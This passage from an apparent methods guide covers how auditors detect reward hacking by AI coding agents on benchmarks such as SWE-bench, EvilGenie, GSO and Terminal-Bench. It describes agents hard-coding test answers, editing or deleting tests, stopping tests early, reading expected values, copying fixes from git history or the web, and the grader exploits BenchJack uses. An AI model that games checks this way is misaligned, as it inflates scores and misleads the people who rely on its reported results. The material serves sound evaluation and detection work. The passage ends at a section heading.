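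An auditor should give the impossible tasks the same prompt, tools and number of attempts as the ordinary tasks. If a warning about special-casing appears only in the impossible tasks, the agent will look more honest than it is in normal use.

### What the rate measures

The pass rate on impossible tasks measures how readily an agent games that kind of task under one set of instructions, not how much of its ordinary score comes from gaming. Suppose an agent honestly solves 80 of 100 ordinary tasks and games 43% of the remaining 20. Gaming then raises its score from 80 to about 89.

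Even this calculation assumes that an agent games tasks it finds too hard as often as it games tasks with a wrong test, and there are reasons to doubt that. Ghosh found that in 16 of the 55 gamed runs in the first main study, the agent put the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any tests. The number of consecutive failed test runs beforehand did not distinguish gamed runs from the others (AUC 0.52). Zhong and colleagues found that agents were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy. Many of these agents seem to have noticed a wrong test and accommodated it, rather than gaming the task after running out of ideas. A model could do either of these often and the other rarely.

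Impossible tasks also miss some kinds of gaming entirely. If an agent copies the published solution from the internet, the altered tests reject it, so the copying goes undetected. A small set of tasks can also miss gaming by chance. An agent that games 10% of impossible tasks has a 12% chance of passing none out of 20 (0.9²⁰).

The developers of GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to speed up real software, have a more basic objection. They argue that contradictory tasks show whether models exploit bad specifications, when the question is whether models game realistic tasks. They say realistic tasks produce plenty of gaming without any contradiction. By their count, up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO are hacks.

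The developers are right that an auditor who wants to know how much gaming affects a benchmark has to study that benchmark. But the 30% figure depends on a language model's judgement of each submission, and the developers concede that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as gaming. Labelling a pass on a well-checked impossible task as gaming takes much less judgement, so an auditor can use such passes to test a detector before applying it to realistic runs, as Zhong and colleagues did with monitors. The labels are reliable only for passes, because an agent that tries to game the tests and fails gets the same score as an honest one.

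### Passing by mistake

Some agents may pass an impossible task because they misunderstood it. In one SWE-bench task, the agent had to update a database component of the web framework Django to stop using two outdated setting names. The altered test required the old name to take priority over its replacement when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task. Bobadilla and colleagues describe a run in which the code passed a faulty test because of an incorrect simplification that did not refer to the test.

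Hiding the tests gives a rough idea of how common such accidents are, because an agent cannot deliberately aim at a test it has never seen. Zhong and colleagues report that most of the few passes under this condition seemed to come from code flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. Such accidents cannot explain a rate like 76%. However, a wrong test that the agent can see might mislead it about what the task requires, so the comparison does not rule out every misunderstanding.

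An agent is less likely to pass a conflicting task by misreading it. A misunderstanding of "median" might lead an agent to return 7 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but no understanding of it would lead to both 2.5 and 7. Conflicting tasks therefore suit an auditor who can run only a few impossible tasks and wants to be sure about each pass. But current models may rarely pass them, as in Ghosh's experiments, so they provide fewer examples of gaming.

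Another option is to ask the agent. Ghosh had each agent write a final report to the user, and all 55 reports from gamed runs mentioned the special case. One agent wrote that its code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". These agents evidently knew what they had done. Neither Sonnet nor Opus had mentioned the special case in any of their 52 gamed runs before Ghosh asked. A confession helps rule out a misreading, but a denial proves little, because AISI found that models do not consistently admit to cheating.

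The instructions also have to explicitly forbid editing the tests. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh at first did not forbid it. In 9 of 12 runs, the model edited the contradictory test, reported the task as done and disclosed the edit, sometimes describing it as a typo fix. Ghosh then forbade edits and told the model to report if the tests could not all pass. The model reported failure in all 12 of the next runs.

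### Agents that do no work

The empty patch in ImpossibleBench's validity check is an example of a do-nothing agent. Such an agent can submit a blank answer, leave every file unchanged or end the run immediately. It should score zero, and running it on a whole benchmark usually takes little compute because it doesn't need a model.

An agent that does no work may score higher than it should for several reasons. The tests may already pass on the unrepaired code, or the grader may treat missing output as success. Sometimes the correct outcome is also to leave things unchanged. Suppose a customer-service agent should refuse a refund, and the grader checks only that the customer's account is unchanged at the end. An agent that never replies to the customer passes. The expected outcome is right, but the grader can't distinguish an agent that correctly refused the refund from one that did nothing.

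Imagine a benchmark of 200 tasks on which a do-nothing agent passes 12. A real agent passes 120, including 11 of those 12. The auditor should leave those 12 tasks out, which changes the score from 60% (120 of 200) to 58% (109 of 188). They should not call the 11 passes gamed, because the agent may have done the work properly. An auditor who has only the totals can say only that up to 12 of the 120 passes may have required no work.

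A score of zero for a do-nothing agent is reassuring but does not show that the grader is sound. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands, required a program component written in C. The tests checked that the compiled functions existed but never called them. A do-nothing agent fails this task, but an agent can pass by supplying useless functions with the right names and doing the real work in another language. The auditor needs an agent that searches for loopholes like this one.

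### Attacking the grader on purpose

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, BenchJack, built at the University of California, Berkeley. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and find where the grader handles material that the tested agent controls. The coding agent then searches for known types of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official evaluation. The exploit may use only information that the tested agent could see and actions that it could take.

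On nine of the ten popular benchmarks tested, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack's exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks. A separate automated audit of 13 benchmarks produced 45 working exploits.

BenchJack found 219 flaws, which the researchers sort into eight types. Four of them concern the boundary between agent and grader:

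- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.
- The grader runs code or other input that the agent supplied.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.

The other four concern answers and scoring. The agent may be able to access the reference answers, or the grader may accept any answer that contains the right words. The scoring rules may fail to check part of the task. If the grader is a language model, text in the submission may influence the grade. Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and the ones that let a single exploit pass nearly every task were mainly flaws in the boundary.

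Repairing the flaws was harder than finding them. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop software. The other benchmarks often had flaws in their basic design that small repairs could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. A stronger attacker might still find exploits in WebArena and OSWorld where BenchJack found none.

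None of this shows that real agents earned their published scores by gaming. BenchJack exploited nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but when Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's logs from the same benchmark, the two kinds of cheating they found accounted for a few tenths of a percent of runs. Their figures are lower bounds, but agents can clearly leave many loopholes unused. An attack like this gives an auditor a list of places to look in the submitted files and action logs.

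### Defective tasks as accidental controls

Some benchmarks contain impossible tasks by accident. Reviewers had checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 and tested it for exploits before its release, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks needed repair. After the repairs, individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upwards, although the ranking of the 19 agents tested stayed much the same.

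Passing one of the 28 tasks before the repair would show that an agent gamed it only if no solution that followed the written instructions could have passed. Most of these defects do not rule out such a solution, or do so only in some cases. A task can have more than one defect.

| Defect | Tasks | Could an honest agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests do not match the instructions | 16 | Yes, by luck, if the tests add an unstated requirement; no, if they contradict the instructions |
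| Software or web content changed after release | 12 | Sometimes, if the agent finds a substitute |
| Too little time, memory or other resources | 8 | Often, with a more economical solution |

How suspicious a pass on a flawed task is depends on the flaw, and two sources describe the flaw in `query-optimize` differently. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the tests required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. An honest agent could still pass if it happened not to change the file. According to the Terminal-Bench release announcement (2026), the tests expected output for Spark SQL, while the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, a different database language. If that was the defect, a pass would be more suspicious, unless the same query worked in both languages.

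Agents passed five of the defective tasks at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards. Some of the early passes may have been gamed, and others may have come from agents that guessed what the tests required, but it is impossible to tell which from the pass rates.

Ghosh found a clearer case among the ordinary LiveCodeBench tasks, which served as a control for honest work. One task had a visible test that contradicted its description, and in three runs the agent made its code fit the test. Ghosh's scoring had counted these runs as honest passes, but a language model judging the runs flagged them, which revealed the contradiction.

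Finding such tasks systematically is difficult. Buchanan and colleagues found that running the benchmark's reference solution to see whether it failed exposed every task that had broken because something outside it changed. But when the tests contradict the instructions, the reference solution may well pass, because its author wrote it to satisfy the tests. The check can therefore miss the tasks that would be most useful as controls. Language models can help by comparing the instructions with the tests, but only 57% of the tasks that the researchers' automated workflow flagged were among those the maintainers repaired, and the workflow missed 29% of the repaired tasks. A person should confirm the contradiction before counting a pass against an agent, preferably without knowing which agents passed.

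## Held-out tests, edited test files and the submitted code

An auditor who has the submitted files as well as the scores can check individual passes on ordinary tasks. The easiest check is whether the agent changed the tests.

### Restoring the original tests

Comparing the test files before and after a run takes almost no time and shows every change. To find out whether a change mattered, the auditor restores the original files and reruns the tests. In the `median` example, the submission passes the edited test but fails the original one, so the pass depended on the edit.

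In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule to label runs automatically. They trained an agent to repair small codebases with failing tests. The agent could edit the tests and the testing framework, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's changes to the tests. They acknowledge that the rule misses other gaming, such as hard-coded answers. It was good enough for their experiment because they inspected the runs and found that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily, but an auditor can't assume the same of another agent.

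In a separate training run, the same researchers found several exploits that leave the test files alone:

- The code ends the test process early, before all the tests have run.
- The agent writes empty stand-ins for functions that the tests barely check.
- The code opens the test file while it is running and reads the expected values.
- The agent changes a library that the tests rely on, so that they pass whatever the code does.
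- The agent decompiles a leftover file that contains the reference solution.

Restoring the test files would not expose any of these. An auditor can catch most changes to libraries by starting from a clean copy of the whole environment and adding only the files that the agent was supposed to change. To catch code that stops the tests early, the grader should count the tests that finished instead of relying on the program's report of success.

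The check can also produce false alarms. If the task is to rename `median` to `middle_value`, the old test calls a function that no longer exists, and updating the test is part of the job. The auditor therefore needs tests that fit the finished task, which may differ from the original tests. Some tests also fail at random, so running both versions several times helps.

### Held-out tests in EvilGenie

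Held-out tests catch some of the gaming that restoring the tests misses. A `median` function that returns 2.5 only for [1, 2, 3, 4] passes the original test but fails on [10, 20, 30, 40]. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well held-out tests detect gaming on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the agent could read and edit the problem statement, a solution file to complete, a file of test cases and a script to run them. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They ran these from a separate file, so code that read its answers from the visible test file would fail.

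They compared three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are from 2025, so the error patterns are more useful now than the rates. A person reviewed any submission that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, any run in which the agent had changed the test files, and anything that one of five language models flagged.

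The reviewers distinguished gaming from "heuristic solutions", which take a shortcut that works for many inputs. One such solution used brute force for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. The researchers consider this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because it might be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve.

Nine of the problems had tests that rejected correct answers or contradicted the instructions. The other 145 problems produced 435 submissions from the three agents. The paper gives percentages for each agent, which convert to these totals:

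| Type of submission | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests but failed a held-out test | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Gamed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent deleted the tests | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The held-out tests flagged the nine submissions in the middle column, but four of those were honest. Of these four, three used algorithms that were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each failed only one held-out test, so it is worth checking how many tests a submission failed before accusing the agent of gaming.

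The held-out tests also missed some bad code. Of the 276 submissions that passed the visible tests, eight contained heuristics or hard-coded answers, and the held-out tests caught five of them. The other three, all heuristic solutions by Claude Code, passed because the problem's test cases were not varied enough. The held-out tests also flagged four of the remaining 268 submissions. These numbers are small, and the reviewers only spot-checked submissions that nothing had flagged, so some of the 258 apparently honest submissions may not be honest.

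Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded submissions failed even the visible tests, because the agent had hard-coded only some of the answers. An auditor can ignore these failures when correcting a benchmark score, but not when measuring how often an agent tries to game its tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, counts gaming only among solutions that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass any test doesn't appear honest.

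### Why an edit is not proof

Gemini CLI deleted test files in five runs on these 145 problems (elsewhere the paper says six), but its solution was correct each time. Its output at the start of one run included a plan to write the solution, run the tests and then remove the test file. Gabor and colleagues think the model learned in training to clean up its own test scripts. An auditor who treated every missing test file as gaming would have flagged five correct solutions.

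In another run, Gemini edited the test script after a failed attempt to run it, apparently because it suspected a fault in how the script handled input and output. It also removed the time limit. The researchers labelled this run as gamed, and it is the one in the table that passed all tests. However, the submitted solution also passes with the original script, so the run would not count as gamed under Baker and colleagues' rule. That rule is a better guide than the researchers' label to whether the score is too high, but removing a time limit is still a good reason to check the agent's other work.

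Some benchmarks automatically restore the tests before grading, which protects the score but hides any edits. Tripathi (2026), in *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, describes a run on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent bugs in open-source software. The agent correctly fixed a bug in the package manager conan and also rewrote a unit test to match its own code. The fix passed the benchmark's own version of the test, and the result did not show the edit. Tripathi examined eight runs by one agent and found edited test files in three of the four that passed.

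Eight runs are too few to estimate a rate, and programmers often update tests when they fix a bug. But an auditor interested in the edits has to compare the test files before the grader overwrites them.

### Problems with more than one right answer

Gaming was far more common on EvilGenie's nine flawed problems, which the researchers call ambiguous, than on the 145 unambiguous ones. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine (44.4%), compared with one of the 145 (0.7%). Claude Code did so on three of the nine and Gemini on two. With only nine problems, the 95% confidence interval for Codex's rate is wide, from about 14% to 79%, but even the lower end is well above its rate on the unambiguous problems.

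One of these problems asks for a pair of positive integers that meets a condition. For one input, any pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent has almost no chance of passing this test unless it copies the expected answer. Such a problem is an accidental impossible task, like the defective ones in Terminal-Bench.

Combining the two groups would give a misleading picture of Codex. Its overall rate would be 5 out of 154, or 3.2%, but four of those five cases came from problems with faulty tests. Held-out tests don't fix this, because an honest solution can also fail them when they accept only one of several correct answers. Three of the nine gamed submissions on ambiguous problems also passed the held-out tests. An auditor should report results on such problems separately or leave them out.

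### Choosing better held-out tests

The number of held-out tests matters most when a shortcut usually gives the right answer. If a shortcut works on 95% of inputs, it has a 60% chance of passing ten independent random tests (0.95¹⁰) but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. More tests of the same kind do not help if the shortcut works on every input of that kind.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in a kernel written by GPT-5.5. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's standard test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. The kernel checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. Its reported speed-up was 374 times.

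Neither fresh random numbers from the same range nor inputs with different dimensions would have exposed this kernel, which switched to a correct calculation when the dimensions changed. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions and tripled the values, divided them by 100 or reversed their signs. Reversing the signs exposed most of the shortcuts. More generally, held-out tests should break the patterns that the visible inputs share.

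Held-out tests can also check whether features work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. A reference program passes both sets, which confirms that both can be passed. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

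The gap between visible and held-out scores exposed an agent using Codex that was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

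A large gap can also come from honest work. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. Calling the whole gap reward hacking therefore overstates the amount of gaming.

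Honest failures are common on other benchmarks too. *SWE-ABS*, a project that writes stricter tests for AI-generated bug fixes, found that about one in five accepted fixes was wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 accepted fixes contain honest mistakes and another two are gamed. If stricter tests reject all 22, only 9% of the rejected fixes are gamed. *Countdown-Code* therefore does not treat a failed hidden test alone as evidence of gaming. It uses a language model to confirm that the code copies values from the visible tests or returns hard-coded ones.

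### Asking a language model to judge the code

A language model that reads the submission can look for hard-coding directly. In EvilGenie, each judge received the problem statement and the final solution, and had to decide whether the code was gamed, heuristic or legitimate. The researchers compared the judges with human reviewers on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. These are the results for three of the seven judges:

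| Judge | Wrongly flagged, unambiguous | Missed, unambiguous | Wrongly flagged, ambiguous | Missed, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues have little evidence for their conclusions that language models are highly effective judges in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests add little. They report 12 gamed submissions, although the judges' results add up to 11, and only four of those were on unambiguous problems. GPT-5 caught all four, but the 95% confidence interval for its recall extends down to 40%. The human labels also depended partly on the judges, because reviewers concentrated on flagged submissions. A gamed solution that every judge missed and that passed the held-out tests would probably have counted as honest.

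Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, and the agent had added a special rule for that case. The judge had not seen the tests, so the rule may have looked like an honest mistake. Showing the judge the visible tests would probably help.

The definition of gaming in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as gamed, but counting heuristic solutions as gaming raises the figure to 25.3%.

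Judges may do worse on harder material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 averages how well a judge identifies each of the two classes, and random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split sample. These transcripts are a harder test than EvilGenie's short solutions because the researchers designed them to be difficult and the judge had to assess the agent's actions as well as its code. Gabor and colleagues also suspect that EvilGenie's solutions are easier to judge than large codebases.

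Judges can also disagree. Zhang and colleagues had two models examine 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and run faster than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 flagged 40 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14, but they agreed on only six. The researchers reviewed those six and decided that four were gamed. The other two hard-coded the length of a loop to match the task's dimensions, which is normal practice in kernel writing. The judges had been told to check whether the code would work for arbitrary inputs, a stricter standard than the task's.

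Even the four confirmed cases are debatable. One kernel computes the running product of a long row of numbers and stops when the product reaches zero. This gives the right answer for any finite inputs, because every later product is also zero. Another kernel multiplies a table of predictions by the wrong set of targets. It passed the hidden tests because the final average, taken over about a billion random values, hardly changed. The code doesn't show whether this was a trick or an indexing mistake.

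Counting only the kernels that both judges flagged made the review manageable but left out wrong code. The researchers report that the eight kernels only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra that happened to give results close enough to pass.

### GSO's HackDetector

GSO has more than 100 tasks from 10 codebases, and each task has an expert solution that a judge can compare with the agent's. An agent solves a task if its changes preserve correctness and achieve at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a judge called HackDetector, which gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's changes, the agent's changes and a short set of criteria for separating real improvements from gaming. GPT-5 judges each case several times independently, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The detector's confidence is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority.

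One example shows why the expert's solution helps a judge. A data library can fetch rows much faster if their numbers are consecutive, and the expert's code checks every number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote faster code that checks only the first, middle and last. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it treats them as consecutive and returns row 3 instead of row 7. The benchmark's tests did not include such a list, but a judge who can see both versions has a good chance of noticing the missing checks.

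The 30% hack rate that GSO's developers cite in their objection to impossible tasks comes from HackDetector. Hacks that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and only 1–5% remained at the 95% speed-up threshold. Hacks therefore affect the benchmark's main score much less than the 30% figure suggests, but they can still change a ranking. OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth after the adjustment for hacks. GSO's leaderboard now has a column of scores with detected hacks penalised.

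Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged. This can reveal false alarms but not hacks the detector missed, and they report neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate.

Taking several votes also helps less than it would if the votes were independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If each of five independent votes were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. When the votes come from one model, a confidence of 100% means only that they were all the same.

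### Which check to run first

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because each one gives the later ones less to explain.

| Check | Extra cost | Gaming it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the test files | Almost none | Anything that leaves the test files unchanged |
| Restore the originals and rerun | One more test run | Hard-coded answers, empty functions, code that reads the expected values |
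| Held-out tests | Writing the tests, plus one test run | Shortcuts that work on the held-out inputs; code that interferes with the test program |
| Language model as judge | One or more model calls per submission | Subtle shortcuts; special cases that look like mistakes |
| Human review | Minutes to hours per submission | Cases in which the code fits both a trick and a mistake |

Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a filter to reduce calls to a judge. On EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, the filter would have left nine of the 276 passing submissions to examine, including both hard-coded ones. It would have missed the three heuristic solutions that passed every test, so an auditor who counts those as gaming should send all passing submissions to the judge. An auditor who wants to count failed attempts at gaming has to send the failing submissions as well.

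Held-out tests are also unaffected by comments in the code, which can mislead a judge into passing it. But a judge can spot code that stops the tests early, and such code might pass the held-out tests too if the same program runs them. None of these checks will reliably catch an agent that copied a correct solution from a leftover file.

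## Changing the environment and running the task again

A counterfactual probe can expose an agent that copied a correct fix. The auditor removes the fix from the environment, runs the task again, and checks whether the agent still succeeds. The probe should change only the suspected loophole and keep the intended task the same. Impossible tasks use a similar idea but change the tests, and regrading a submission with the original test files is also a small probe.

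Suppose the repository that contains `median` is a copy of a public project whose maintainers have since fixed the function. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can find the fix with one command and paste it in. The auditor can test for this by deleting the later history and running the agent on the same bug again. One failure could be chance, but a lower pass rate over many tasks would suggest that the agent had relied on the history.

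### What to change

| Change | What success may have depended on | Legitimate help it may also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Remove repository history | Finding the later fix in the repository | Older commits that explain the code |
| Cut internet access | Finding the fix or the tests online | Documentation, packages, discussion of the bug |
| Replace fixed inputs | Recognising the test data | None, if the new inputs are equally hard |
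| Measure time outside the agent's reach | Tampering with the timer | Unusual but valid ways of running the code |
| Repair the grader | The flaw that the repair removes | Correct solutions that the new checks reject |

After repairing a grader or moving its timer, the auditor can often regrade the same submission, which avoids random variation in the agent's behaviour. Removing history or internet access changes what the agent can do, so the agent has to repeat the task.

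Deleting a branch does not immediately remove its fix from a repository. Git keeps commits for some time after the last branch pointing to them has gone, so an agent may still recover the fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), one of several projects that had to deal with leftover history, explains that an earlier cleanup covered Python repositories but left the fixes in all the others. The harness in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reduces the repository to a single commit, deletes every pointer to other commits and purges the leftover history. It also discards all files written under one condition before starting the next, because a Git reset does not remove every new file, and a leftover solution would spoil the comparison.

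Some precautions leave gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the organisation moved the history to a hidden folder in the same container and blocked five GitHub addresses for its own runs. An agent might still find the folder by searching the whole disk, or find a copy of the fix on another website. The organisation warns that these measures may not be comprehensive.

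### A paired comparison

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks with the full history and passes 140, then attempts the same 200 without the history and passes 110.

| | Passed without history | Failed without history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with history | 104 | 36 | 140 |
| Failed with history | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 tasks whose result changed. If removing the history made no difference, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The expected number of losses would be 42/2 = 21, with a variance of 42/4 = 10.5. With b losses and c gains, the squared distance from the expected number, divided by the variance, is

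(b − (b + c)/2)² / ((b + c)/4) = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is (36 − 6)² / 42 = 21.4. By chance, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would occur by chance about 3 times in a million, according to an exact calculation.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Treating 140 out of 200 and 110 out of 200 as results from unrelated sets of tasks would give a statistic of only 9.6. The auditor should also report the size of the drop, 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 21. These calculations assume the tasks are independent, so 36 losses from a single codebase would be weaker evidence.

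### Noise and placebos

McNemar's test shows that the total fell by more than chance would explain, but not which of the 36 lost passes depended on the history. An agent often gets different results on the same task, so the auditor also needs a rerun with nothing changed. If this rerun loses 10 of the 140 passes and gains 9 others, around 10 of the 36 losses might have happened anyway, and it would be wrong to call all 36 runs gamed.

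An unchanged rerun matters even more if the auditor repeats only the tasks that the agent passed, because the score will tend to fall even without gaming, as in Chicago's retests. Running the conditions at the same time also helps, since a developer may update the model between runs.

A placebo disrupts the environment much as closing the loophole would, but leaves the loophole open. For a test of repository history, the auditor could give every commit a new identifier without deleting any. For a test of internet access, the auditor could route traffic through the same filtering software without blocking anything. If the score also falls under the placebo, the disruption caused some of the original drop.

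*ReplayRCA* (2026) is a protocol for finding the step at which an agent went wrong. It restores the environment to a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. As a placebo, it also restores the same step and replays the agent's own action before letting the agent continue. Both runs involve the same interruption and are equally subject to chance. The method requires an environment that can reproduce every earlier result exactly, which a live website cannot do.

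A placebo does not account for legitimate help that the real change removed. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some bug reports contain links and images that an agent without web access cannot open. A narrower change removes less legitimate help. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing only the history after the original bug report, so agents can still consult older commits.

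*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* also uses a cruder rule for agents whose settings cannot block Git's history commands. If the log of a successful run contains `git log` or `git show`, the run counts as a failure. This rule would fail many honest runs. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran audited 339 runs for the software company Superconductor. Every agent had used Git commands, most commonly `git log`, but only 49 had retrieved the solution.

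### Coding agents that look up the fix

SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs from public repositories, so the fixes are usually online and may also be in the repository's history. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study of how often agents look up these fixes. An automated auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at the model's highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the full run but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

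Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness that replaced the history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to an approved list of package registries. The table also includes results from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
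| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Gaming made recent progress on Multilingual look much larger. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness, but only 6.0 points higher in the strict harness.

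Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or about 637, and the audit found that it had looked up the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 400. Under the strict harness, it passed only about 103 fewer tasks. If nearly all of those losses were among the tasks where it had looked up the fix, the model could pass about three quarters of those 400 without looking it up. Rerunning tasks with a loophole removed therefore measures how often the agent needed the loophole, which can be much less than how often it used it.

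Even the lower scores may be too high, because cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model memorized in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

Cursor's design also has weaknesses. It closed both routes at once, so we can't tell how much of each drop came from the web and how much from the history. Jain describes no placebo and gives no margins of error, and a one-point difference on SWE-bench Multilingual's 300 tasks is only three tasks. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later history from their own environments, but Cursor was using older copies. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt, because agents tried to game the tasks more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

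Other studies have changed only the history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* compares eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after a full cleanup. None scored higher afterwards, and the largest drops were 8.0 points for Opus 4.7 and 5.0 for Kimi 2.6. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times on SWE-bench Pro. Without the later history, scores fell by 6.87 points for Opus 4.6, 3.66 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.32 for GPT-5.4.

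Opus 4.6's drop of almost seven points is hard to reconcile with Cursor's finding that it lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. An audit by Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, also found that Opus 4.6 used this loophole. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve classed more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed from both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as cheating. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues urged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, which may have had the same effect as Cursor's instruction to keep working. A drop measured in one harness is therefore a poor estimate of gaming in another.

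Models can also retrieve solutions when the tasks come from a private repository. The tasks in Rajendhran's audit came from Superconductor's own code, and of the 49 runs that retrieved the solution, 32 reused it directly and 17 relied on it without copying. After Superconductor removed the later history and blocked GitHub, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness fell from first place to eighth.

Reading the logs of both conditions can show which route an agent took. *GameLogicBench* (2026) pairs runs that have open internet access with runs that have none, searches the logs for web addresses, queries and commands, and inspects what those returned.

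### Replacing the answer with a wrong one

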